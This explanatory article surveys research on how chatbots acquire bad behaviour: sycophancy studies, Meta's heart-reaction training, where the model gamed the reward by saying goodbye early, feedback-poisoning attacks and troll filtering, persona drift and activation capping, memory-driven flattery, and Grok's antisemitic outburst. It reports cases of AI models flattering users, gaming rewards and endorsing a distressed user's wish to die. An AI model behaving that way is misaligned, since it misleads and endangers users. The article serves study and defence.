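*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, reports experiments on this question. Earlier researchers had mostly measured sycophancy as agreement with a false claim, for example that Nice is the capital of France. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) likewise defines it as endorsing a false belief that the user's message reveals. Neither definition covers calling a cruel speech hilarious, which involves no such factual error. Cheng and colleagues therefore counted how often a model endorsed something the user had done or planned to do.

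A study compared 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, with people and found that the models endorsed users' actions 49% more often. For 3,027 everyday requests for advice, the figure was 48%, and people endorsed the action 39% of the time. The article doesn't make clear whether the 48% is a relative increase, which would put the models' rate at about 58%, or a gap in percentage points, which would put it at about 87%.

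Another test, which is easier to interpret, used 2,000 posts from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum in which the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Fortune (2026) quotes one Reddit reply about litter, which explained that the place had no bins because visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed the action in 47% of 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature. Several newer generations have since replaced the models tested.

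Three experiments with 2,405 US participants tested how flattery affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where others had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either supported or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model for eight turns. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes. Making the replies sound less human did not significantly reduce these effects.

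People nevertheless preferred the flattering replies, rating them 9% to 15% higher in quality, and were 13% more inclined to use the same source again. This undermines the safeguard in the groom's example, where a separate quality score counted against flattery. If that score comes from the people who were flattered, it may favour flattery too, and then even a very low weight on approval would not prevent it. The study measured whether people intended to return after a single conversation, not whether they did. It also had no neutral replies for comparison, partly because participants tended to read neutral answers as support.

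*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that a chat might distort users' beliefs, or lead them to judgements and actions that didn't fit their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But among chats with user feedback, moderate and severe cases received a thumbs up more often than average. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". If one of them had pressed thumbs up when the message first appeared, training on that rating would have counted the message as a success. Users who leave feedback may not be typical, and the study could not track most of the consequences.

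Users quoted in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) stopped chatting with the AI once they noticed its flattery, and used it only for practical tasks. Such reactions could discourage developers from building systems that flatter everyone. But they could also bias the ratings further towards flattery, because people who stop chatting no longer rate those conversations, and the ones who remain may like flattery more.

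### What happened when Meta trained on real reactions

Meta has tried training on approval with real users and a much larger model. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart-shaped "Love" reaction in the company's chatbot. They trained a scoring model on a million examples to predict which answers would receive a heart, then used its scores to train versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. In that training, helpfulness had a weight of 0.7, safety 0.3, and hearts 0, 0.1 or 0.3, depending on the version.

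| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (baseline) | (baseline) | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The heart reactions come from an A/B test with at least a million prompts per version. Hearts are rare, so a 28% increase means a rise from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. Meta had to accept a noticeably lower helpfulness score to gain those 28 hearts. The weights aren't directly comparable with the 3/7 in the groom's example, because Meta applied each score to its own set of prompts instead of adding the scores together for each answer.

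The model gamed the score by saying goodbye more often, as the "bye" column shows. Users often left a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. As a result, the model ended conversations too early, and with the highest weight it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and their tone became more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Han and colleagues suggest counting hearts only when an answer has already scored well for helpfulness, but they did not test this.

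Meta ran into similar problems with its chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions built to increase engagement. The team also trained models to predict thumbs up, but concluded that these were unsuitable as a direct reward. Users often gave no reaction to a clarifying question and then rewarded the final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over useful questions. Thumbs up also clustered around flattering farewells, which Nie and colleagues connect to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

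Meta optimised the twelfth version of its system too heavily for predicted preference. On conversations from real users, its scoring model rated the new version above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, when 50% to 65% was normal. On internal conversations, the win rate was only 43.7%. In the live test, engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning, and uses predicted thumbs up only to help choose training examples.

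That rule protects against habits that people dislike, but it may do much less to prevent flattery that they enjoy, because engagement is still the measure of success. Nie and colleagues list many checks on the characters' answers, including ones for emoji, preachiness and false refusals, but none for siding with a user who is in the wrong.

Neither Meta paper reports the kind of targeted manipulation that Williams and colleagues found. However, the papers don't report any comparison of how the models treated susceptible and other users, so such targeting could have gone unnoticed. The papers do show that training on real reactions changes a large model's personality, and that the model can exploit accidental patterns in those reactions.

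### Does everyone get the flattery, or only those who want it?

Targeting requires a model to recognise susceptible users, which it often can't do. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when users' wishes are hidden in *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to improve the emotional reactions of simulated users. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the team varied their share from 0% to 50%. The team then tested the models on 1,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, half by people the community had judged at fault.

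The original model cleared at-fault posters of blame about 34% of the time. Training without validation-seeking users left this rate unchanged. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of training users who wanted validation raised it by three to four points, so it would reach roughly 50% if half the users wanted validation.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the model had become worse at telling who was at fault. They used two measures from signal-detection theory. If H is the rate at which the model clears innocent posters, F the rate at which it clears guilty ones, and z converts a rate into a position on a normal curve, then:

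- Discrimination: d′ = z(H) − z(F)
- Criterion: c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

A higher d′ means that the model separates the two groups better, and a lower c means that it clears people more readily. Training lowered c without reducing d′, so the model became more lenient towards both groups but could still tell them apart.

Asking for honesty gave no measurable protection. When at-fault posters asked the model to tell them directly if they were wrong, the rate at which it cleared them still rose by 11 points, compared with 13 when they made no request. Training on other users' approval therefore made the model less critical even of people who wanted criticism.

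When the team gave the model users' goals during training, it now cleared posters seeking validation at least 96% of the time, whether or not they were at fault, and became stricter with at-fault posters who had other goals. Williams and colleagues found similar targeting. The Qwen models' results on standard sycophancy tests again showed almost no change.

These users were simulated too, and the models were no bigger than the one in the original experiment. Zhang and colleagues also examined models that other groups had trained for empathy and released. Five of the six usable models told at-fault posters they were not at fault more often than their starting models did, even when the posters asked for honesty. The training had changed other things as well, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of validation-seekers. The team had predicted the effect in advance for two of the models,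 and one of those did not clearly show it.

The difference between hidden and visible goals matters for products with memory. A chatbot that knows nothing about the groom may become slightly too kind to everyone who shows it a speech. If a developer trains it on conversations that include saved notes about each user, it could learn to flatter the groom in particular.

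## How can hostile users teach a system bad behaviour, and what keeps them out?

Unlike the groom, who rated his chatbot honestly, some users set out to corrupt a system, as Tay's attackers did. *Feedback poisoning* means deliberately giving ratings or text that teach a system bad behaviour. A hostile user might write abuse, hoping the system will imitate it, or praise the system's worst replies and complain about its best. The developer can try to remove such material before training on it.

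### What Meta found when it opened BlenderBot 3 to the public

Meta has provided an unusually detailed record of a chatbot learning from the public. In August 2022 it released BlenderBot 3, which has 175 billion weights, on a website for adults in the United States. The bot could search the web and kept a long-term memory. Users could give any reply a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and say whether a bad reply was off topic, nonsensical or rude. They had to promise not to provoke the bot into offensive statements on purpose, according to the company's announcement, *BlenderBot 3* (Meta AI, 2022).

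Users still got offensive statements out of Meta's chatbot. Information Age reported that the bot claimed Donald Trump was still president and repeated antisemitic stereotypes. Fortune (2022) quotes Joelle Pineau, Meta's head of fundamental AI research, who called some of the replies "painful" but argued that public demos are important for building robust systems. Pineau also said that users had flagged only 0.11% of the bot's replies as inappropriate.

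Users' flags were a poor measure of how often the bot replied inappropriately. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes over 353,000 conversations and 155,000 items of feedback from the bot's site. Paid reviewers judged a sample of about 13,000 messages, with three reviewers for each. They found 1.1% of the bot's replies inappropriate, about ten times the rate at which users had flagged them. Of the replies that users had flagged as inappropriate, the reviewers judged 45.8% to be good. Together, these figures imply that users' flags caught at most about one in twenty of the inappropriate replies.

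Trolls explain only a little of the mistaken flagging. Reviewers disagreed with 50% of the "inappropriate" flags in hostile conversations and 44% of those in ordinary ones. Many of the other mistaken flags may come from honest disagreement about what counts as offensive.

According to Xu and colleagues, about 30% of participants held adversarial or toxic conversations. They counted a conversation as adversarial or toxic if Meta's safety classifier, which labels messages as safe or unsafe, flagged more than 5% of its messages. In a conversation of average length, about 23 messages, two flagged messages were enough. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the cut-off is fairly arbitrary. Lowering it to 1%, where a single flagged message is nearly always enough, raises the share of conversations counted as adversarial from 26% to 47%.

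| Reviewers' verdict | Standard conversations | Adversarial conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Human messages: good | 75.4% | 45.5% |
| Human messages: inappropriate | 4.8% | 23.0% |
| Bot replies: good | 85.5% | 77.2% |
| Bot replies: inappropriate | 0.6% | 2.4% |

The bot was much more polite than the people it talked to. Based on the number of replies in each group, about 62% of its inappropriate replies came from adversarial conversations. The other 38% came from standard conversations, so keeping trolls out wouldn't have prevented them.

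### Was the trial before the launch really calmer?

Before the launch, Meta ran a small trial with people who came through advertisements. Xu and colleagues report that these people were far less adversarial than users after the launch, set off the safety classifier less often, and said much less about divisive politics or Meta itself. The press and social media had not yet taken an interest in the bot, which would explain the difference if publicity attracted people who wanted to see it fail.

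This supports the objection, raised over Tay, that a closed trial can't reproduce how the public behaves. But Xu and colleagues give no figures for the trial, and an earlier report fits poorly with their account. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes early users whom Meta recruited through limited advertising, probably for the same trial. Reviewers judged 31% of these users' messages bad, and 42% of the bad ones rude or inappropriate. Rude or inappropriate messages therefore made up about 13% of all the messages these users sent, compared with 10.3% after the launch. The two samples may not be comparable, but the published figures don't show that users behaved better during the trial.

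Xu and colleagues also think a product's design affects how much hostility it attracts. In LIGHT, an earlier fantasy game, players talked in character and earned points for good role-play, and most behaved well. A separate study of BlenderBot found that giving the bot a friendly face encouraged friendly conversation. Measures like these reduce the amount of hostile material the developer has to find later.

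### Screening conversations for abuse

The simplest defence is to run a classifier over the conversations and throw out the hostile ones. Xu and colleagues included in their data release a version without any conversation in which the human had triggered the safety classifier.

Such a filter is only as good as its classifier, which may not have been trained on the kind of abuse a particular product attracts. The classifier Meta used during the demo scored 51 out of 100 on messages from the demo, on a measure that counts both missed abuse and false alarms. A version that Meta retrained on such messages scored 98. The comparison is unfair to the old classifier, because any abuse that remained in the demo was abuse it had missed. Retraining also lowered the score on an older test of deliberately tricky messages from 86 to 79.

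Throwing out hostile conversations discards good feedback along with the bad, since someone who insults a chatbot may still rate it honestly. In adversarial conversations, reviewers approved of 81% of the replies that users had liked and 77% of those that users hadn't rated. Likes from these conversations therefore carried some information, though less than in standard conversations, where the figures were 92% and 85%. Hostile conversations also provide examples of what the bot should learn to handle.

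A polite troll causes the opposite problem. His language gets past the classifier, and his ratings do the damage.

### Estimating how far to trust each user

Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, looked for trolls by checking each user's labels against everyone else's. Their method splits the data into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and compares the model's predictions for the remaining part with the labels users gave. The team repeats this for every part to measure how often each user disagrees with the model. It then removes everyone who disagrees more often than a chosen limit, and deletes individual suspicious labels from the users who remain.

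A softer version gives every rating a trust score:

trust = α × f + (1 − α) × g

Here f is the probability that the model gave to the user's label, g is the average of f over the same user's other ratings, and α sets the balance between the two. Suppose a user marks a cruel joke as harmless, and the model gives that label a probability of 0.3. With α = 0.5, the trust score is 0.6 if g is 0.9, but 0.25 if g is 0.2. A developer who discards ratings that score below 0.5 would keep this one in the first case and drop it in the second.

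The team tested several methods on sets of 200 labelled messages, about ten per simulated user. Half the users were trolls. The table gives the error rates of the resulting safety classifiers.

| Who supplied half the labels | No defence | Delete suspicious labels | Delete suspicious users, then labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest users (no trolls) | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Trolls who usually reversed the correct label | 31% | 19% | 12% |
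| Careless users who often labelled at random | 16% | 8% | 8% |
| Trolls who marked everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% |
| "Gaslight" trolls who sent only subtle abuse and marked it safe | 21% | 31% | 28% |

Against ordinary trolls, looking at whole users cut the error from 31% to 12%. That is most of the possible improvement, because even a perfect filter would have left an error of 8% from having less data. But the method also removed a lot of good material, since only 54% of what it removed in this test came from trolls.

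Every method failed against gaslight trolls. Removing suspicious users raised the error from 21% to 28%. Ju and colleagues suggest that the methods failed partly because nobody in the data had labelled such subtle abuse correctly, so the model had no good examples to compare with the trolls' labels. This failure is particularly relevant to a persona, because people who fed a companion witty cruelty without swear words and rated it harmless would look a lot like gaslight trolls.

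Ju and colleagues also tried their softer method on 527 messages from real BlenderBot 3 conversations. Considering a user's other messages again worked better than judging each message alone. But the test only covered spotting abusive messages, so it doesn't show that the method can spot dishonest ratings from real people.

### Checking a lesson with other users

Another option is to have several users judge the same reply and go with the majority, much as Liu and Mazumder wanted K other users to confirm each new fact. Suppose that a share p of raters always mislabel, the rest are always right, and the developer picks n raters at random for each reply. The majority is then wrong with probability

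Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where the sum runs over every k greater than n/2, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k raters out of n. For three raters and p = 0.3, this is 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216.

| Share of raters who mislabel | Majority of 3 wrong | Majority of 5 wrong | Majority of 25 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21.6% | 16.3% | 1.7% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 84.6% |

Adding raters helps when most of them are honest and does harm when most are not. About 30% of BlenderBot's participants were hostile, and many of those seem to have rated honestly, so adding raters would help there. But this assumes that the developer chooses the raters at random. If users choose what to rate, an organised group of 1% of users can still be the majority on the few replies it cares about.

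*Learning to love diligent trolls* (Ilagan, 2023) showed that a developer can sometimes recover the right labels even when most raters are trolls. Five simulated users from a pool of 50 labelled each of 200 real messages as safe or unsafe. "Diligent" trolls reversed the correct label most of the time, while "lazy" trolls mostly labelled at random.

Ilagan then applied *latent class analysis*, a statistical method that uses only the record of who gave which label to which message. It sorts the messages into two groups and estimates how often each user calls the messages in each group safe. Two users who nearly always disagree are informative because, on nearly every message, one of them must be wrong. The labels alone don't show which group is safe, so Ilagan assumed it was the larger one, as it should be for any decent chatbot.

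The voting formula helps explain why this works for one kind of troll and not the other. In Ilagan's most extreme case, trolls are 90% of the users and corrupt 95% of their labels, while honest users make mistakes 5% of the time. If the trolls are diligent, a single label is wrong with probability 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86, and a majority of five is wrong about 98% of the time. Labels that are wrong this often are almost as useful as correct ones, because the developer can reverse them. If the trolls are lazy, a single label is wrong 43% of the time and a majority of five about 37%. Reversing those labels would make more of them wrong, and there is little other information to recover.

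Ilagan's results fit this. Latent class analysis was highly accurate against the diligent trolls in this case and always beat the majority vote. Against lazy trolls, it was highly inaccurate and sometimes did worse than the vote. The trolls in the 60% row of the table above are perfectly diligent, so the method should correct many of the labels that voting gets wrong.

This doesn't make a troll majority safe in practice. Ilagan's users were synthetic, and each rated 20 messages on average, about five times as many as Ju and colleagues' approach would have needed. A real system would also need messages to rate, and few people who confide in a companion chatbot would want strangers to grade their conversations. Ilagan acknowledges this privacy problem.

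### Holding data back before training

These checks take time, which isn't available when a system learns live. Meta never updated BlenderBot 3 live, despite the talk of continual learning. Shuster and colleagues explain in a footnote that training happens in large successive batches. Meta could therefore collect conversations for months and decide what to do with them before they affected anyone.

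To build the next version, BlenderBot 3x, Xu and colleagues paid reviewers to label about 23,000 messages as good or bad. They trained a scoring model on these labels, users' own ratings and existing safety datasets, then used it with an improved safety classifier to label the bot's past replies. If a user had written something unsafe, they threw out the "good" examples from that user's conversations. They then trained the chatbot in three rounds to make good replies more likely and bad ones less likely.

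The paid reviewers' labels were far more useful, one for one, than the public's. A scoring model trained on users' ratings, from a pool of about 94,000, agreed with the reviewers 80.7% of the time. Removing unreliable users with Ju and colleagues' method raised this to 82.0%. A model trained on fewer than 2,000 of the reviewers' labels did slightly better, at 82.5%, and the full set of their labels reached 88.8%. The comparison favours the reviewers because the models were tested against their verdicts. Even so, a developer worried about poisoning would probably do better to pay for a small set of trusted labels than to rely on cleaning up a large set of untrusted ones.

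Even without a coordinated attack, training a smaller model, with 3 billion weights, to copy what people had written to the bot lowered its quality score from about 83% to 79%.

The full process worked much better. Reviewers rated 94.4% of BlenderBot 3x's replies as good, compared with 85.3% for BlenderBot 3, and the share of inappropriate replies fell from 1.3% to 0.4%. This is good evidence that a developer can improve a chatbot with data from a public that includes many hostile people. But the test used 213 conversations that had been harmless up to that point, so it doesn't show whether the new bot could withstand hostile users.

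In a harder test, training the smaller model on the scoring model's labels raised its general quality score from 83.3% to 90.4%, but lowered its share of safe replies in the most hostile conversations from 64.2% to 59.8%. The team then added training examples in which the bot responded to unsafe messages by suggesting a change of subject. When these examples all used one stock phrase, the bot repeated it far too often, and its quality score dropped to 39.7%. The team then varied the phrase and trained the bot not to use it in harmless conversations. With these changes, the quality score returned to 90.4% and the share of safe replies was 99.6%. The real share is probably lower, because the classifier that measured it had also helped to select the training examples.

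### Limiting the weight of any one account

In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated the training of small open models and found that a single ordinary user's feedback could lastingly change what a model tells everyone.

One defence is to limit how many ratings from each account count towards training. If 10,000 people each rate one reply and another person rates 2,500, that person supplies 20% of the ratings. A limit of ten per account reduces the share to 0.1%. The trust scores that Ju and colleagues use don't replace a limit, because they measure how plausible a user's labels are, not how many there are. Meta AI says its techniques filter out suspicious feedback or give it less weight, but a prolific user whose ratings look normal still has a lot of influence.

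One person can get around a limit per account by opening many accounts, and a crowd like the one on 4chan already has them. Ten ratings can also be a tiny share of the total but all the feedback on an obscure topic, so a developer could also require ratings from several unconnected users before training on anything new.

Some more recent defences deal with bad labels during training. *SAFER* (2025) examines a scoring model with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. Researchers can use these features to find and correct preference labels that look wrong or have an unusually large effect. This could help with subtle abuse, where comparing users with one another failed, but only if the scoring model has a feature that picks up the abuse.

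Direct preference optimization trains a model on pairs of answers, each labelled with the one people preferred. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) assumes that some bad labels will get through, and adapts the method to tolerate a limited number of reversed labels, including ones an attacker has chosen carefully. Earlier robust methods for training on a fixed set of preferences mostly dealt with random errors, which are easier to handle than deliberate ones. The developer still has to guess how many labels an attacker could reverse, and the adapted method does nothing about honest ratings like the groom's.

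## How does a personality shift without retraining?

A chatbot can turn nasty halfway through a conversation because of the text in its context. In some newer systems, that text includes a file about the system's own personality, which the system can edit. Screening the training data can't stop this kind of change, because the change involves no training.

### Why a conversation changes the character

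Even after fine-tuning, a model can play characters other than the helpful assistant, and the transcript affects which one it plays. If the joke lover keeps asking for nastier jokes and the model supplies them, his requests and its jokes together look like a conversation with a cruel comedian.

This evidence can build up quickly. For example, suppose the replies come from either a kind assistant or a cruel comedian, with starting odds of 99 to 1 in favour of the assistant. If each exchange is three times as likely if the comedian is replying, the odds after n exchanges are 99 to 3ⁿ. The assistant is still slightly more likely after four exchanges (99 to 81), but the comedian is more likely after five (99 to 243). The numbers are invented and a model doesn't do this sum explicitly, but learning to predict text rewards something similar. Role-play is faster because a message such as "you are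 a cruel comedian" supplies most of the evidence at once.

The system prompt may also lose influence as a chat gets longer. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models became much less faithful to the persona in their system prompt within a few turns, because they gave less weight to the prompt when choosing their next words.

Microsoft encountered persona drift in February 2023, soon after it added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. According to GeekWire, the bot's "split personality" upset the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose so much that he couldn't sleep. Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge* that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or depart from "our designed tone". It thought that long sessions confused the model. It also noticed, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft on what it learned in the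 first seven days*, that the bot sometimes answered in the tone of the question. Microsoft then limited conversations to six turns, though it intended to raise the limit. Such a limit applies equally to all long conversations, though later research suggests that some are riskier than others.

### Finding a persona inside a model

As a model processes text, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called *activations*. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey and four co-authors introduced *persona vectors*, which represent traits such as sycophancy as directions in these activations. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains the method. Researchers collect some responses that show the trait and some that don't, average the activations for each group, and subtract:

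persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

Without retraining the model, researchers can strengthen the trait by adding a multiple of this vector to the model's activations, or weaken it by subtracting one. They can also monitor the trait by measuring how strongly the activations point in the vector's direction.

Lu and colleagues, some of them at Anthropic, applied the same idea to a model's whole character. They studied Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B (the last number in each name is the model's size in billions of weights). Each model answered the same 240 questions in each of 275 roles, such as editor, jester and ghost. The team discarded answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, then averaged the activations for the rest.

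The main difference between the roles was almost the same in all three models. It ranged from fantastical characters, such as bards and ghosts, to evaluators and consultants, which were close to the model's default persona. The team defined the *Assistant Axis* as the default assistant's average activations minus the average across the roles.

Moving the model's activations along the axis changes its behaviour. When Qwen was playing an economist and the team asked where it came from, it answered that it was a language model from Alibaba. After they pushed its activations away from the assistant end, it answered that it was born in São Paulo.

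A reply's position on the axis is its *projection*. To calculate it, researchers multiply each activation by the matching number in the axis and add up the results. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but this example uses two, with the axis v = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1.

| Reply | Activations | Projection onto the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the chat | (5, 5) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7.0 |
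| Later in the same chat | (5, 1) | 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8 |
| In a different chat | (9, 2) | 0.6 × 9 + 0.8 × 2 = 7.0 |

The model drifts 3.2 units away from the assistant persona between the early and later replies. The reply from the different chat has the same projection as the early one, even though their activations are far apart. A single axis therefore can't detect every change of personality, and in principle a model could become crueller without moving along it.

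### Which conversations cause drift?

Lu and colleagues had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four topics. The tested models stayed close to the assistant end during coding and writing help, but drifted far from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. All three tested models showed this pattern, regardless of which of three language models played the user.

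The models tended to drift when users revealed emotional vulnerability, pressed them to describe their inner experience, or asked them to write in a particular voice. The joke lover's requests would probably fall into the last group. Technical questions and clearly defined tasks kept the models in character.

The content of a user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So drift depends more on what the user has just said, and less on accumulated evidence, than the 99-to-1 example suggests. These influences are hard to separate, though, because each message also depends on the conversation so far.

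If the latest message has the most influence on a model's personality, the right kind of message should restore its usual one. In one test, a prompt gave Qwen the role of a broker of insider information, and it consistently answered unethical questions. After the user made several ordinary requests for explanations and practical advice, Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range. When then asked for help getting a fake passport, it refused in half of the attempts.

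Drift also makes harmful answers more likely. The team asked Qwen 440 harmful questions after each of 2,750 opening exchanges in which it had played a role. Qwen tended to answer harmfully more often when its opening reply was further from the assistant end, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. Distance alone did not reliably distinguish benign roles from harmful ones. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but Qwen gave more harmful answers as the demon.

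In some conversations, the user did not ask for anything harmful. In one, a simulated user came to believe that he was uncovering a theory of AI sentience, and mentioned that his family was worried. Qwen called him "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". In another, Llama told a simulated user in severe distress that it had never met anyone like them, and later supported their wish to leave the world behind.

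### What does it cost to keep a model in character?

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent drift with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum projection onto the axis. If h is the model's activations, v the axis and τ the minimum, the method replaces h with

h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

where h·v is the projection. With τ = 5 in the example above, the early reply already projects to 7 and doesn't change. The later reply projects to 3.8, so the method adds 1.2 × v, which changes its activations from (5, 1) to (5.72, 1.96) and raises its projection to exactly 5.

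The team set the minimum, τ, close to the default assistant's typical value and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. It then tested the models with 1,100 prompts that told them to play a harmful character. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the team replayed the conversations about sentience and distress, the capped models were more measured and encouraged the users to talk to other people.

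However, about 40% of the harmful answers remained. The team also chose the best settings using the same tests that produced these figures, which probably makes the method look somewhat better than it is. None of the four capability tests covered fiction or role-play, where a user may want the model to behave very differently from the default assistant. Capping could remove part of what the user wants from a comedy writer or a companion with a strong character.

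The method requires access to a model's activations, which most outside testers of commercial systems lack. Lu and colleagues regard putting it into a product as an open problem. They simulated the users and tested neither frontier models nor models that reason step by step, so these figures may not hold for current assistants.

### Do long chats and memory increase sycophancy?

Memory can carry a shift into new conversations. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students in the United States used the team's chatbot for their ordinary questions, sending an average of 90 queries each. The team then asked five models about ten personal conflicts adapted from the "Am I the Asshole" forum. Forum members had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all ten, so an answer counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest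 that the user had done anything wrong.

Each model answered with no context, with a participant's full chat history, or with a memory profile that a language model had extracted from that history.

| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with the user's chats | Change with a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
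| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | No significant change |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |

In three of the five models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversations behind it. But the profile came with an instruction to personalise the answer, and Jain and colleagues suspect that the instruction may have mattered more than the facts about the user. Some of the effect had nothing to do with the user. Llama became 15 points more sycophantic, and Gemini 9 points, after unrelated, computer-generated conversations. The result for GPT 5.1 shows that a model can have access to a user's history without becoming more flattering, at least on these ten questions.

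The team also asked participants whether explanations of political topics reflected their own views. Giving the model their chats had no significant effect by itself. The explanations moved towards a user's politics only if the model could infer those politics from the chats, and then by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

The length of a conversation seems to matter less than what the earlier text contains. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises a study by Prasad that ran 80,433 trials on six models and has not been peer reviewed. Length reliably affected sycophancy only in models that used fewer than about 20 to 24 billion weights at a time. Sycophancy depended much more on whether the earlier text tended to agree with the user or correct them.

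Repeated pressure has a clearer effect. In *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), three models answered questions whose answers they demonstrably knew. All three gave in more often when the user stated wrong opinions over several rounds than when the user stated one only once. *Why LLMs Give In* (2026) reports the same pattern for medical claims, where models gave in about 2% to 3% of the time in single-turn trials and 6% to 9% in longer ones. Fake sources made models give in more often in single-turn trials but less often in longer conversations, where the rate fell from 8.7% without fake sources to 5.7% with several.

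### Why a short note can do more harm than the whole chat

In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) explain how memory can make sycophancy worse. They took 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral dilemmas, and had language models write short conversations in which a user expressed a related misconception. They then gave five models the question with either the whole conversation or what one of three commercial memory systems had stored from it. They counted how often a model that had answered correctly without any context switched to the answer the misconception suggested.

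On the moral dilemmas, GPT-5.2 switched 5.7% of the time when given the whole conversation. With stored memories, the rate was 18.1% for the memory system Zep, 34.3% for MemOS and 41.2% for Mem0. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 1.6% with the whole conversation to 40.2% with Mem0. The effect was much smaller on the science and medical questions, where GPT-5.2's rate rose from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

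The team blames the way these systems extract memories. Suppose the groom says that a wedding speech should humiliate somebody, and the chatbot explains why that is a bad idea. The memory system may store his opinion and drop the chatbot's reply, so the next conversation begins with only his opinion. Mem0 stored an average of only 1.3 notes per moral conversation.

Two comparisons support this explanation. With Mem0, the sycophancy rate on moral dilemmas was 43.7% when the assistant in the stored conversation had supported the user's misconception, and 42.1% when it had objected. The rate fell to 6.9% when the user accepted the objection and admitted the mistake. So Mem0 stored corrections that came from the user but mostly left out those from the assistant. Sycophancy also fell when the team changed a memory system to keep the assistant's side of the conversation or summarise the whole exchange.

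The conversations were synthetic, and the three memory systems are not the ones built into ChatGPT or Claude, so the rates may differ in those products. The same kind of loss could occur within a single long chat, because some products automatically summarise older messages to save space. In Straight Arrow's *Why some chatbots keep talking when they've stopped making sense*, Jordan Gąsior-Kavishe of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that such a summary could preserve odd behaviour, especially around how the user likes the bot to treat them.

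*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 200 questions that came with stored beliefs about the user. The median model failed on 97% of the questions. The team had used a search program to find combinations of memories and questions that made models fail. The result therefore shows that memory can produce sycophancy in nearly every model, but it is weak evidence of how often this happens in ordinary use.

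### How other people's posts changed Grok

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI said the cause was an update to code outside the language model, which for 16 hours made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones (statement reproduced in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts*, 2025). The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic racist posts* quotes xAI as saying the update began at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, so it would have ended at about 3 p.m. the next day.

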